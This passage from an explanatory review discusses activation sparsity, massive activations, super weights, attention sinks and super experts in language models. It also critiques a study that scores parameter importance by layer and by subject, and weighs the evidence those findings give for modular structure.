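Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tests. Models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tests where they did well, but there was no clear trend. Some of the variation may be noise. A model that gets half of 1,000 questions right loses 1% of its accuracy if it gets five more wrong.

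Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, found similar robustness using a different measure. They set the smallest 70% of activations to zero in current gated models. For most models, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 3%. They also plotted the activations in one layer of Qwen3-8B and found them sharply concentrated around zero.

Szatkowski and colleagues also tested two other kinds of model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion on each token. It runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. Each expert is a small feed-forward layer, so the experts themselves can also be sparse. Their critical sparsity was at least as high as that of ordinary models. Some experts in a layer were much sparser than others, but the average hardly changed from one test to another.

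The other model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion model, which starts with a masked text and fills it in over many steps. Its critical sparsity averaged 68.1%, and ranged from 50.8% on a test of pronoun resolution to 83.3% on one of physical common sense. That average is well above the 51.9% for Llama3.1-8B, but it comes from a different set of tests. On three tests common to both sets, LLaDA tolerated only slightly more sparsity.

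The top-p rule chooses a new set of neurons for every token, so a critical sparsity of 74% does not mean that one could delete 74% of the neurons. The rule also ignores the outgoing weights, so it may drop some activations that matter. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the achievable sparsity, since a more careful choice of activations might allow more.

### Equal sparsity with and without groups

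*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes earlier research as "suggesting that LLMs implicitly learn modular structures", because particular inputs activate predictable, sparse parts of the network. The predictability is important because a module requires the same neurons to matter together whenever the model performs a particular function, and sparsity measures only how many neurons matter for a token.

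Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and we record which ones are active (1) or inactive (0) on two pieces of code and two recipes. In one possible model, the neurons form groups:

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In another, their activity is scattered:

| Input | A | B | C | D |
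|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both models have a sparsity of 50%. Every input activates two neurons and every neuron is active on two inputs, so no measurement of sparsity could distinguish the models. But in the grouped model, removing A and B removes both of the neurons active on each piece of code and none of those active on recipes. In the scattered model, every neuron is active on one piece of code and one recipe, so any set of neurons we remove is as active on code as on recipes.

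Higher sparsity would not show that a layer is modular. In a layer of 100 neurons with 95% sparsity, 5 neurons are active on each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose those 5, so the layer could use a different set on each of 75 million tokens. Modules also don't require high sparsity, as the grouped model shows.

Real layers with similar sparsity can differ greatly in how often they reuse the same neurons. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, the first layer used 4.1% of its neurons on an average token and the last layer used 3.0%. But over a batch of 8,192 tokens, the first layer used only 13.3%, while the last used 95.6%. Within a text, more than a third of the neurons the first layer used were active on at least 31% of the tokens. This suggests that those neurons do something general, so the reuse does not look modular.

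Sparsity can also stay the same while the active neurons change. When LLaDA wrote code, about 80% of its activations were dispensable at every step. But when Szatkowski and colleagues compared the active neurons at each step with those at the start, the overlap (the number active at both divided by the number active at either) fell quickly as the model filled in the text. This does not rule out modules, since the model may need different functions at different stages.

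Mirzadeh and colleagues found some evidence that models reuse neurons. About half of the neurons in OPT-6.7B remained unused over the first 150 tokens of a text. If every token activated a random 3% of the neurons, only about 1% would remain unused. However, the 1% figure applies only if all neurons are equally likely to be active. Suppose half of them are never active and each of the others is active on a random 6% of tokens. The average is still 3% and half remain unused, even though the neurons are active independently of one another. To detect modules, one would have to show that certain neurons are active together more often than their individual frequencies predict, and that this depends on what the model is doing.

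Researchers can also make a model sparser without trying to separate its functions. Cetin and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average size of the activations. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to fewer than 30, while accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. The penalty discourages activity but does not reward the model for using the same neurons on similar inputs. The resulting model might still be modular, but we could not infer this from its sparsity.

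Li and colleagues showed that sparsity can arise even without a penalty that encourages it or a real relationship between inputs and labels to learn. They trained a transformer to classify images with random labels. By the end of training, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active, and the same was true when they replaced the images with random pixels.

They explain this with a calculation about the start of training. Suppose the network's output is the sum of pⱼvⱼ over its active neurons, where pⱼ is a neuron's activation and vⱼ is its vector of outgoing weights. If the target is y and the loss is half the squared distance between output and target, the gradient for the activation of neuron i is

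vᵢ · (Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − y)

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random with mean zero, and are unrelated to one another and to the target. Every term therefore averages to zero except the product of vᵢ with itself, which leaves pᵢ times the average of |vᵢ|². This is positive, so training pushes the activation down. In effect, every active neuron initially adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce it is to make the neurons less active. The calculation no longer holds once the weights have adapted to the data, although in T5 the decline continued for some time before levelling off.

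A classifier trained on random labels can still memorise them, and sparsity might help it do so. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated new random pictures and labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same pair twice and had nothing to memorise. Some middle layers became less sparse than in the ordinary model, but still only about 10% to 20% of their neurons were active, down from half at the start of training.

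## A few enormous activations and single weights the model cannot lose

Although most neurons have little effect on any one token, a few values in a language model's hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest, and models can fail completely without them. Setting a single weight to zero also makes some models fail. Despite their importance, these values and weights are poor evidence of modules, because they matter for every kind of text. The large values can also distort measurements of everything else.

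### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a hidden-state value whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values at each layer, of which at most four were massive. In LLaMA2-70B, some massive activations exceeded 15,000. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes even larger ones in Gemma 3 that overflowed a common 16-bit number format, whose maximum is about 65,500.

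Massive activations occur in a few fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B, they are in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they are in dimensions 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

They also hardly change from one text to another. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was 1.1% of the average. To test whether the models needed these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with either zero or their average, only at the block where they first appear. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia text and average accuracy on five tests.

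| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no damage. The models therefore depend on the massive activations, but not on any information these carry about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, constants that a layer adds whatever its input. Massive activations are an extreme case of zero and mean ablation giving different results, in a family of models where the two gave similar results on grammar tests.

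Massive activations are different from outlier features, which are dimensions of the hidden state with fairly large values at many tokens. An earlier definition of outlier features requires values above 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the tokens. By that definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them is a dimension with massive activations.

### Super weights

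Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations back to individual weights, which they called super weights. Entry j of a feed-forward layer's output is

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ xₖ

where xₖ is the activation of neuron k and Wⱼₖ is its outgoing weight to entry j. If one activation and one of its outgoing weights are both far larger than usual, their product makes up nearly the whole sum.

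This makes a super weight easy to find. Yu and colleagues ran a model once on a single prompt and recorded the largest activation and the largest output in each feed-forward layer. In Llama-7B, both jumped in the third block. The activation belonged to neuron 7003 and the output to entry 3968, so the super weight is the one that connects them. They then set this weight to zero and repeated the search until the spikes were mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer super weights, and none had more than six. Further training to follow instructions did not change the super weights' positions.

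Setting Llama-7B's one super weight to zero raised its perplexity on encyclopedia text from 5.67 to 1,211.11. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, not far above guessing. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.51% to 0.52%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some larger than the super weight, reduced average accuracy only to 69.22%. Without the super weight, the model favoured common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", its top prediction changed from "cold" (81.4% probability) to "the" (9.0%).

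The super weight feeds a dimension that has massive activations, which is 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%. But when Yu and colleagues restored the activation without restoring the weight, accuracy recovered only to 50.09%, and perplexity was still 720.57. The super weight must therefore do something else, perhaps at other tokens, since the same matrix processes all of them.

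A model may need the effect of a super weight without needing that particular weight. *Superweight Surgery*, an informal report, describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered around 93% of the lost performance, but used a different pattern of weights spread along the row. Training only super weights also seems to be a poor way to teach a model something new. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tried this with between 100 and 8,192 such weights, by a much looser definition than Yu's, and failed.

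### From an early layer to the attention sink

In many attention heads, later tokens give most of their attention to the first token, even when it is irrelevant to the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for such a token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks, mainly in LLaMA2-7B.

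Massive activations start at the first token, which attends only to itself because there are no earlier tokens. The attention layer therefore applies the same fixed transformation at that position in every text, pushing the hidden state towards one direction. The token's identity hardly matters. When placed first, 99.65% of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 possible tokens developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks develop them in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

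An early feed-forward layer then amplifies this direction. A gated layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input, so doubling the input can quadruple the output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues approximate entry k of the output as

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the layer's input, s is the direction that triggers the effect, and λₖ is a constant that is very large for a few entries. Since those entries share nearly the same s, they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions.

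This formula assumes that the activation function SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this was approximately true in only one of six models, LLaMA-2-7B. They argue that the effect depends on a single entry of the layer's input. If that entry has a large positive value x, a neuron with a positive gate weight for it contributes roughly

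x² × (gate weight) × (other incoming weight) × (outgoing weights)

while a neuron with a negative gate weight contributes almost nothing. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the entry is number 894. It averages about 8.8 at the first token, and in the example they show, every other entry there is below 2 in size. One neuron, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the squared size of the contributions that grow with x². In LLaMA-2-7B, the same calculation picks out two neurons, one of which is number 7890, the neuron whose outgoing weight Yu and colleagues had identified as the super weight.

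To test the effect on attention, Mao and colleagues overwrote entry 894 at the first token of ten sentences. Setting it to −7.5 or lower cut the average share of attention on that token in the next block from 0.89 to about 0.46. The share stayed near 0.89 when they set the entry to −2.5 or higher, including values around zero, which are normal for other tokens. So a strongly negative value can weaken the sink, but the sink does not seem to depend on the entry being large. Other parts of the input probably help to trigger it.

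Once massive activations enter the hidden state, they stay there because each block adds its output to its input. In the affected dimensions, blocks in the middle of the network typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

Before each attention layer, the model normalises the hidden state. The usual method, RMSNorm, computes

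RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / |h|

where d is the number of entries and |h| is the length of the vector. (Each entry also has a learned scale, which we can ignore here.) Suppose a hidden state is (2000, 1000, 1, −1). Its normalised version is about (1.79, 0.89, 0.0009, −0.0009). If the last two entries were −1 and 1 instead, the result would be almost the same. Normalisation therefore turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical vectors, whatever else their hidden states contain.

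An attention head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's "query" and the other's "key", both computed from the normalised vectors. It then applies softmax to turn these scores into shares of attention. The sink token's normalised vector is nearly constant, so its key is too, and some heads learn queries that match it. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed slightly positive scores for sink tokens and mostly negative scores for others. For example, if the first token scores 1 and nine others score −3, the first token receives 86% of the attention.

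The head then adds almost the same vector from the sink token to its output every time. This may be useful partly because a head's attention shares must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes instead that sinks and massive activations together keep attention from mixing the tokens' information too much.

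### Models without massive activations

Changes to the architecture can remove massive activations, attention sinks or both. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. This model performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. A version with a special sink token at the start of every text still had them.

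Sun, Canziani and colleagues made such comparisons at a larger scale, using 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Entry-by-entry function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
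| Gate on every entry of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but neither depends on the other in every architecture. Extra normalisation greatly reduced the size of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. When models were trained without the early positions, sinks became much rarer and the largest activation grew tenfold. Gated feed-forward layers are not essential either, since models with purely linear feed-forward layers, or with attention layers alone, still had sinks and built up activations above 600 over several layers.

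The attention gate in the table comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. If X is the layer's normalised input and Y is the output of its heads, the gated output is

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where W is a learned matrix and σ gives values between 0 and 1. When a head has nothing useful to add, its gate can close, so the head does not need a sink. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, this cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. Gating the values that a head collects from each token, instead of its final output, also cut the largest activation, to 125, but 29.7% of the attention still went to the first token.

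Researchers disagree about whether normalisation can be removed without harming the model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing it eliminates the outliers but harms performance or stability, whereas the model in the table that replaced normalisation did no worse than the standard one. Newer designs do not always reduce sinks and outliers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found stronger sinks and larger outliers in a version of LLaMA-3.2-1B that changes how layers pass on their outputs.

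### Super experts

In mixture-of-experts models, a few experts produce the massive activations. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for experts with extremely large outputs in the layers where massive activations form. It found 3 among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 10 among 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1, and 1 among 256 in Mixtral-8x7B.

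In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three experts are in consecutive early blocks, and each adds to the same massive activations. Skipping all three whenever the router chose them eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, average accuracy on nine tests fell from 70.22% to 55.00%. Skipping three random experts instead gave 70.36%. With reasoning switched on, the score on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, as the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1's average on five difficult tests fell from 75.64% to 1.81%.

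The same experts stood out on web pages, encyclopedia articles, Chinese exam questions, school mathematics and code, both before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The router gives them exceptionally high scores at the first token, but every text has a first token, so these scores are not evidence that the experts specialize in a subject.

### Important parts that are not modules

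Removing super weights or super experts does far more damage than removing random parts of the same kind, so they easily pass the test of necessity. But the damage extends to almost everything the model does, so they fail the test of low damage elsewhere. They are also active on every kind of text, which means they aren't selective for subjects or tasks. Super weights could therefore rank near the top of a list of the model's most important parts for chemistry, and also for law or French. Li and Subramani found this problem with whole layers, but it also occurs in parts as small as one weight.

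Such a part can still look specialised if removing it hurts some tasks more than others. Without its three super experts, and with reasoning off, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 52.7% of its score on school mathematics but only 4.3% on easy science questions. This gap is more likely to come from the tests than from the experts being a mathematics module. A mathematics answer takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, while the science test only requires a choice between a few given answers. The model's perplexity on encyclopedia text also rose from 8.70 to 59.86, so the damage was not confined to mathematics.

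Mean ablation avoids part of the problem because it leaves constant activations in place. It doesn't help with a single weight, which always equals its own average. Researchers can also compare a part's importance across subjects, or exclude the most active parts, as one 2026 study of languages and school subjects did with the top 0.1% of neurons.

### How large values distort comparisons

Large values can make unrelated hidden states look alike. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000, and each has a squared length of 10,001. Their cosine similarity is therefore 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though their small entries do not overlap. If we subtract 100 from the first entry of each, the similarity falls to 0.

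*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured how much of this effect came from each dimension. For vectors u and v, dimension i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

to the cosine similarity, and the contributions of all dimensions add up to the total. In the example, the first dimension contributes 0.9999 and the others contribute nothing. In the transformers that the paper examined, a few such "rogue" dimensions dominated the similarity between any two tokens. Random pairs of tokens therefore looked alike even though most of their dimensions had little in common. One remedy is to standardise each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, before comparing vectors. Another is to compare the ranks of the entries instead of their sizes. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed the oversized dimensions from nineteen text encoders,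 and found that these dimensions were responsible for the difference between cosine and rank measures.

This is another reason to be cautious about the similarity patterns in the 2022 OPT study. Its author compared only tokens near the end of each text, which avoids the massive activations at the first token, but rogue dimensions can affect ordinary tokens too. The high similarity between nearly all attention outputs in the first layer might come from a few large entries. The version that preserved relative lengths would not fix this, since large entries dominate a dot product whether or not it is divided by the vectors' lengths.

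Massive activations can also make a token look unusually different from its neighbours. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, plotted distances between hidden states in five mixture-of-experts models and found that the distances to the first token formed a separate group of extreme points.

Massive activations can also mislead searches for selective dimensions. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, which is small relative to its value but 235 times the 0.6 of a more ordinary activation in the top 1%. If we ranked activations by their absolute difference between code and recipes, this one could come first by chance. Yet fixing it and the model's other massive activations at their averages changed accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

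## How strongly each weight matters, by layer and by subject

A super weight matters for every kind of text. Finding out whether other weights matter only for some subjects requires a measure of importance that covers the whole model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, computed one for Llama-2-7B on several kinds of questions and text. They concluded that the early ("shallow") layers use many weights, mostly the same ones for all material, while the later ("deep") layers use fewer weights, which vary with the material. If so, the model would have a general-purpose first half followed by more specialised parts. Their measurements are consistent with this, but other explanations fit about as well, and some of their own tests gave the opposite of the result it predicts.

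In this paper, a "layer" is a whole transformer block. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference. Several results differ from those in an earlier version by Wang, Dai and Sui (2024).

### The score of a single weight

Let D(w) be the model's score for its most likely next token, as a function of one weight w while all other weights stay fixed. Setting w to zero changes this score by |D(w) − D(0)|. Measuring this for every weight would take nearly seven billion runs of the model for each text, so Wang's team estimated the change with a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on:

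D(0) = D(w) − w × D′(w) + ½w² × D″(w) − ...

Keeping only the slope gives the parameter activation score:

|D(w) − D(0)| ≈ |w × ∂D/∂w|

A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.003 has a score of 0.00006.

The gradient itself has two factors. Suppose a weight connects entry j of a layer's input to entry i of its output. For one token, its score is

|w × xⱼ × gᵢ|

where xⱼ is the value of the input entry and gᵢ is the rate at which D changes with the output entry. (With several tokens, one adds up xⱼ × gᵢ over the tokens before taking the absolute value.) A weight therefore has a low score if the weight is tiny, if its input is near zero, or if the rest of the model is insensitive to its output.

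The estimate can fail when a weight is far from zero. For example, suppose D(w) = 4w − w² and w = 2. Removing the weight changes the output by 4, from D(2) = 4 to D(0) = 0. But the slope at w = 2 is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so the weight's score is 0. Most weights in a trained model are close to zero, where the terms the score omits are small, so the error should matter mainly for unusually large weights. Wang and colleagues call their calculation "very rough".

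Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, interpret the same product differently. They replace D with the model's loss, keep the sign, and prove that, up to sign, the product equals the gradient of the loss with respect to log |w|, so increasing a weight by 1% changes the loss by about 1% of the product. This approximation is good for small proportional changes but may be poor for deleting a weight, which is a 100% change.

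Gradient estimates also seem to be less reliable in some parts of a model than in others. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns a ranking of a model's parts. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked parts, and replaces the rest with their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. The weaker gradient methods agreed with this ranking about attention heads but disagreed about feed-forward layers. About two thirds of the weights in each block of Llama-2-7B are in the feed-forward layer, so a comparison of weight scores may have the same problem. However, Arora's team did not check single weights.

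Another limitation, which comes from the choice of D, is that a weight can have a high parameter activation score without affecting the prediction. This can happen when the weight raises every token's score by the same amount, because the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

### Comparing two inputs

Each weight has a score for each input, so a layer's scores for one input form a vector with about 200 million entries. Wang's team compared inputs by the cosine similarity of these vectors, which they call LLMDcos. As with hidden states, a few large entries can dominate the result. Suppose a layer has three weights, with scores of (3, 1, 0) on one input and (3, 0, 1) on another. The dot product is 9 and each vector has a length of √10, so the similarity is 9/10, or 0.9, although only the first weight has a nonzero score on both inputs. If that weight were important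 for every text, as a super weight is, we could learn little from the similarity about the subjects of the two inputs.

The similarity also depends on how many weights are active. Scores are never negative, so even unrelated score vectors have a positive cosine. If each input activates a random half of the weights with equal scores, the expected similarity is about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for a random tenth. We should therefore expect higher similarity in densely active layers even if the two inputs have nothing in common.

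### Dense shallow layers and sparse deep ones

Wang's team scored all seven weight matrices in each layer: four in attention and three in the feed-forward part. They used five sets of test questions:

- BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage
- HumanEval, programming problems in Python
- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects
- SIQA, questions about social situations
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a description

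They also used two collections of general text, C4 (web pages) and WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles). For each source, they took 64 samples, averaged each weight's score over them, and counted the weights whose average exceeded 0.00002. The preprint reported this analysis only for BoolQ, HumanEval and MMLU.

On all five sets of questions, the first layer had few active weights. The number rose over the following layers and fell again in the second half of the model. The layers with the most active weights had well over 100 million, more than half of each layer's total. "Sparse" and "dense" therefore describe layers relative to one another, and the counts depend on the threshold. A later experiment on the 40-layer Llama-2-13B used a threshold of 0.000005, a quarter of the usual value.

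The shallow layers looked much the same on general text as on the questions, but the deep layers had more active weights, especially for C4. Averaging could produce this difference. Suppose a weight scores 0.0002 on one text in eight and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.000025, so it counts as active for the whole collection. If deep layers use different weights on different texts, a varied collection will appear to activate many weights even if each text activates few. The C4 result therefore supports the idea that deep layers are specialised, but the counts do not measure how many weights a single text uses.

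Later work has found a similar pattern with other measures. Datta and colleagues scored the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and found the largest average scores in the early to middle layers. Scores peaked in the early layers for HellaSwag and in the middle layers for school mathematics and programming. For each dataset, the peak came at the same relative depth in all three models. *ADEPT* (2025) also found that importance was highest in the lower layers of four models and generally decreased with depth, apart from a rise in the second-to-last layer.

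When Datta's team took only the two highest-scoring weights per million, most were in the last layer. A layer can therefore have a low average score and still contain many of the most sensitive weights.

### Similarity across subjects

Wang's team next compared inputs from BoolQ, HumanEval and MMLU, using 64 samples for most comparisons and 16 for comparing HumanEval with itself. When both inputs came from the same dataset, LLMDcos was about as high in the deep layers as in the shallow ones. When they came from different datasets, it was higher in the first 12 layers than in later ones. In the published version, the team reported the same tendency in Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In the preprint, they tested the original Llama-7B instead of Llama-3-8B, and described Qwen-7B and Llama-2-13B as deviating somewhat from the pattern.

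In the deep layers, similarity fell between datasets but not within them. If it had fallen only because fewer weights were active in those layers, it should have fallen within datasets too. Something about the deep layers must therefore differ between datasets.

The high similarity in shallow layers is harder to interpret, because many weights are active there, which produces some overlap by chance, and a few large scores could raise the similarity further. Similarity was especially high in the second layer in every comparison between datasets. Yu and colleagues had found Llama-2-7B's super weight in that layer, so the peak may reflect a few weights that the model needs for every text. Wang's team did not report the similarity with the highest-scoring weights excluded.

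### Related data or similar answers?

Third, Wang's team found that similarity in deep layers is higher between more closely related datasets. To test this, they averaged LLMDcos over layers 20 to 30 of Llama-2-7B for nine datasets. The table shows six of the nine, including PIQA, which asks the model to choose between two ways of doing a practical task.

| | HellaSwag | MMLU | SIQA | PIQA | HumanEval | C4 |
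|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| MMLU | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| SIQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| PIQA | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| C4 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Code clearly differs from everything else. But several other values are surprising if deep layers are organised by subject. HellaSwag and PIQA both concern everyday common sense, yet HellaSwag is much closer to MMLU's exam questions (0.63) than to PIQA (0.32). MMLU questions are very similar to one another (0.70), although the test covers subjects as different as law and chemistry. Two web pages from C4 are less similar (0.14) than a HellaSwag question and a programming problem (0.21).

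The answer format might explain this better than the subject does. HellaSwag, MMLU and SIQA are all multiple-choice tests with three or four options. If the prompts label the options with letters, the most likely next token is usually one of the same few letters. The parameter activation score measures each weight's effect on that token. In the last layer, the gradient starts from the weights that produce the token's score, so it starts from the same weights for any two inputs that lead to the same letter, whatever their subjects. Two web pages, by contrast, will usually lead to different next tokens.

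*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found direct evidence of this problem in hidden states. In a pilot experiment with full multiple-choice prompts, the hidden states at the last token grouped by the letter the model was about to predict rather than by the content of the question. The paper's main experiments therefore left out the answer choices. Wang's team suspected a similar but smaller effect, in which the specific answers in BoolQ and MMLU slightly raised similarity in the last layers.

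They also compared LLMDcos with human judgements of whether two sentences have similar meanings, using 256 sentence pairs from each of two standard collections, STS-B and SICK. They measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if LLMDcos and the human judgements put the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | STS-B | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 |
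| Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.43 | 0.52 |

So the scores carry some information about meaning. But sentences with similar meanings also tend to share words, and the experiment did not compare LLMDcos with a simple count of shared words. It also used only deep layers (20 to 30, or 20 to 38 in the 13B model), so it cannot show that deep layers reflect meaning better than shallow ones. Wang's team suggest that LLMDcos is more a measure of the abilities an input requires than of its meaning, and that the larger model may pack these abilities more densely into its weights.

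### Pruning some layers more than others

If shallow layers have more active weights, it should be better to remove more weights from the deep ones. Wang's team tested this using Wanda, a method that removes weights without retraining the model. Wanda gives the weight from input j to output i the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input entry j on a sample of text, called the calibration set. Unlike the parameter activation score, this leaves out how sensitive the model is to the output. Standard Wanda removes the same share of weights from every layer, which in these experiments was the lowest-scoring 50%.

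The preprint used a simple rule that removed 45% of the weights in layers 2 to 17 of Llama-2-7B and 55% in the other layers, keeping the total at 50%. But it describes the rule inconsistently. One sentence says the aim was to make layers 2 to 17 "more sparse", which would mean removing more of their weights, while the next paragraph says they lost "only 45%". The second version fits the theory, and the published paper corrects the first.

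The published paper also replaces the fixed shares with a formula. If Nᵢ is the number of active weights in layer i, it computes

nᵢ = σ((Nᵢ − mean) / standard deviation + 2/i)

share removed = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − nᵢ / average n)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A layer whose n is 1.5 times the average loses 45% of its weights, and one with half the average loses 55%.

The correction term 2/i reduces pruning in the first layers. Suppose the first layer's count is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The correction would raise n from 0.18 to 0.62, which is probably above average, so the layer would lose fewer weights than most instead of more. Since the first layer had few active weights, the formula partly overrides the finding it is meant to test. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the first two layers should be pruned more.

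These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with C4 as the calibration set. Lower is better for perplexity, and the other rows are accuracies.

| Test | Unpruned | Same share in every layer | By layer (preprint) | By layer (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 5.12 | 6.46 | 6.38 | 6.39 |
| BoolQ | 76.95% | 77.73% | 73.05% | 76.95% |
| SIQA | 54.30% | 40.23% | 41.41% | 43.36% |
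| PIQA | 53.13% | 51.56% | 51.17% | 52.34% |
| HellaSwag | 34.77% | 29.30% | 34.38% | 35.55% |
| MMLU | 42.19% | 37.11% | 35.55% | 33.98% |

Choosing how much to prune from each layer gave better perplexity than ordinary pruning in all four models in the published paper, which is some support for the first finding. But the gain in Llama-2-7B was small. Ordinary pruning raised perplexity by 1.34, and pruning by layer reduced that increase by 0.07.

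The accuracies are less convincing. Accuracy on HellaSwag improved in all four models, but accuracy on BoolQ fell in three of them, and accuracy on MMLU fell in Llama-2-7B in both versions of the paper. Wang's team attribute the difference between HellaSwag and BoolQ to HellaSwag being more closely related to C4, but by their own measure its similarity to C4 is 0.17, compared with 0.16 for BoolQ.

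Chance may explain more. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test had 256 questions. If so, the preprint's gain on HellaSwag amounts to 13 questions and its loss on BoolQ to 12. The unpruned model was also close to guessing on some tests, scoring 53.13% on PIQA, where guessing would give 50%, and 34.77% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%. On such tests, small changes are weak evidence about whether pruning has damaged an ability.

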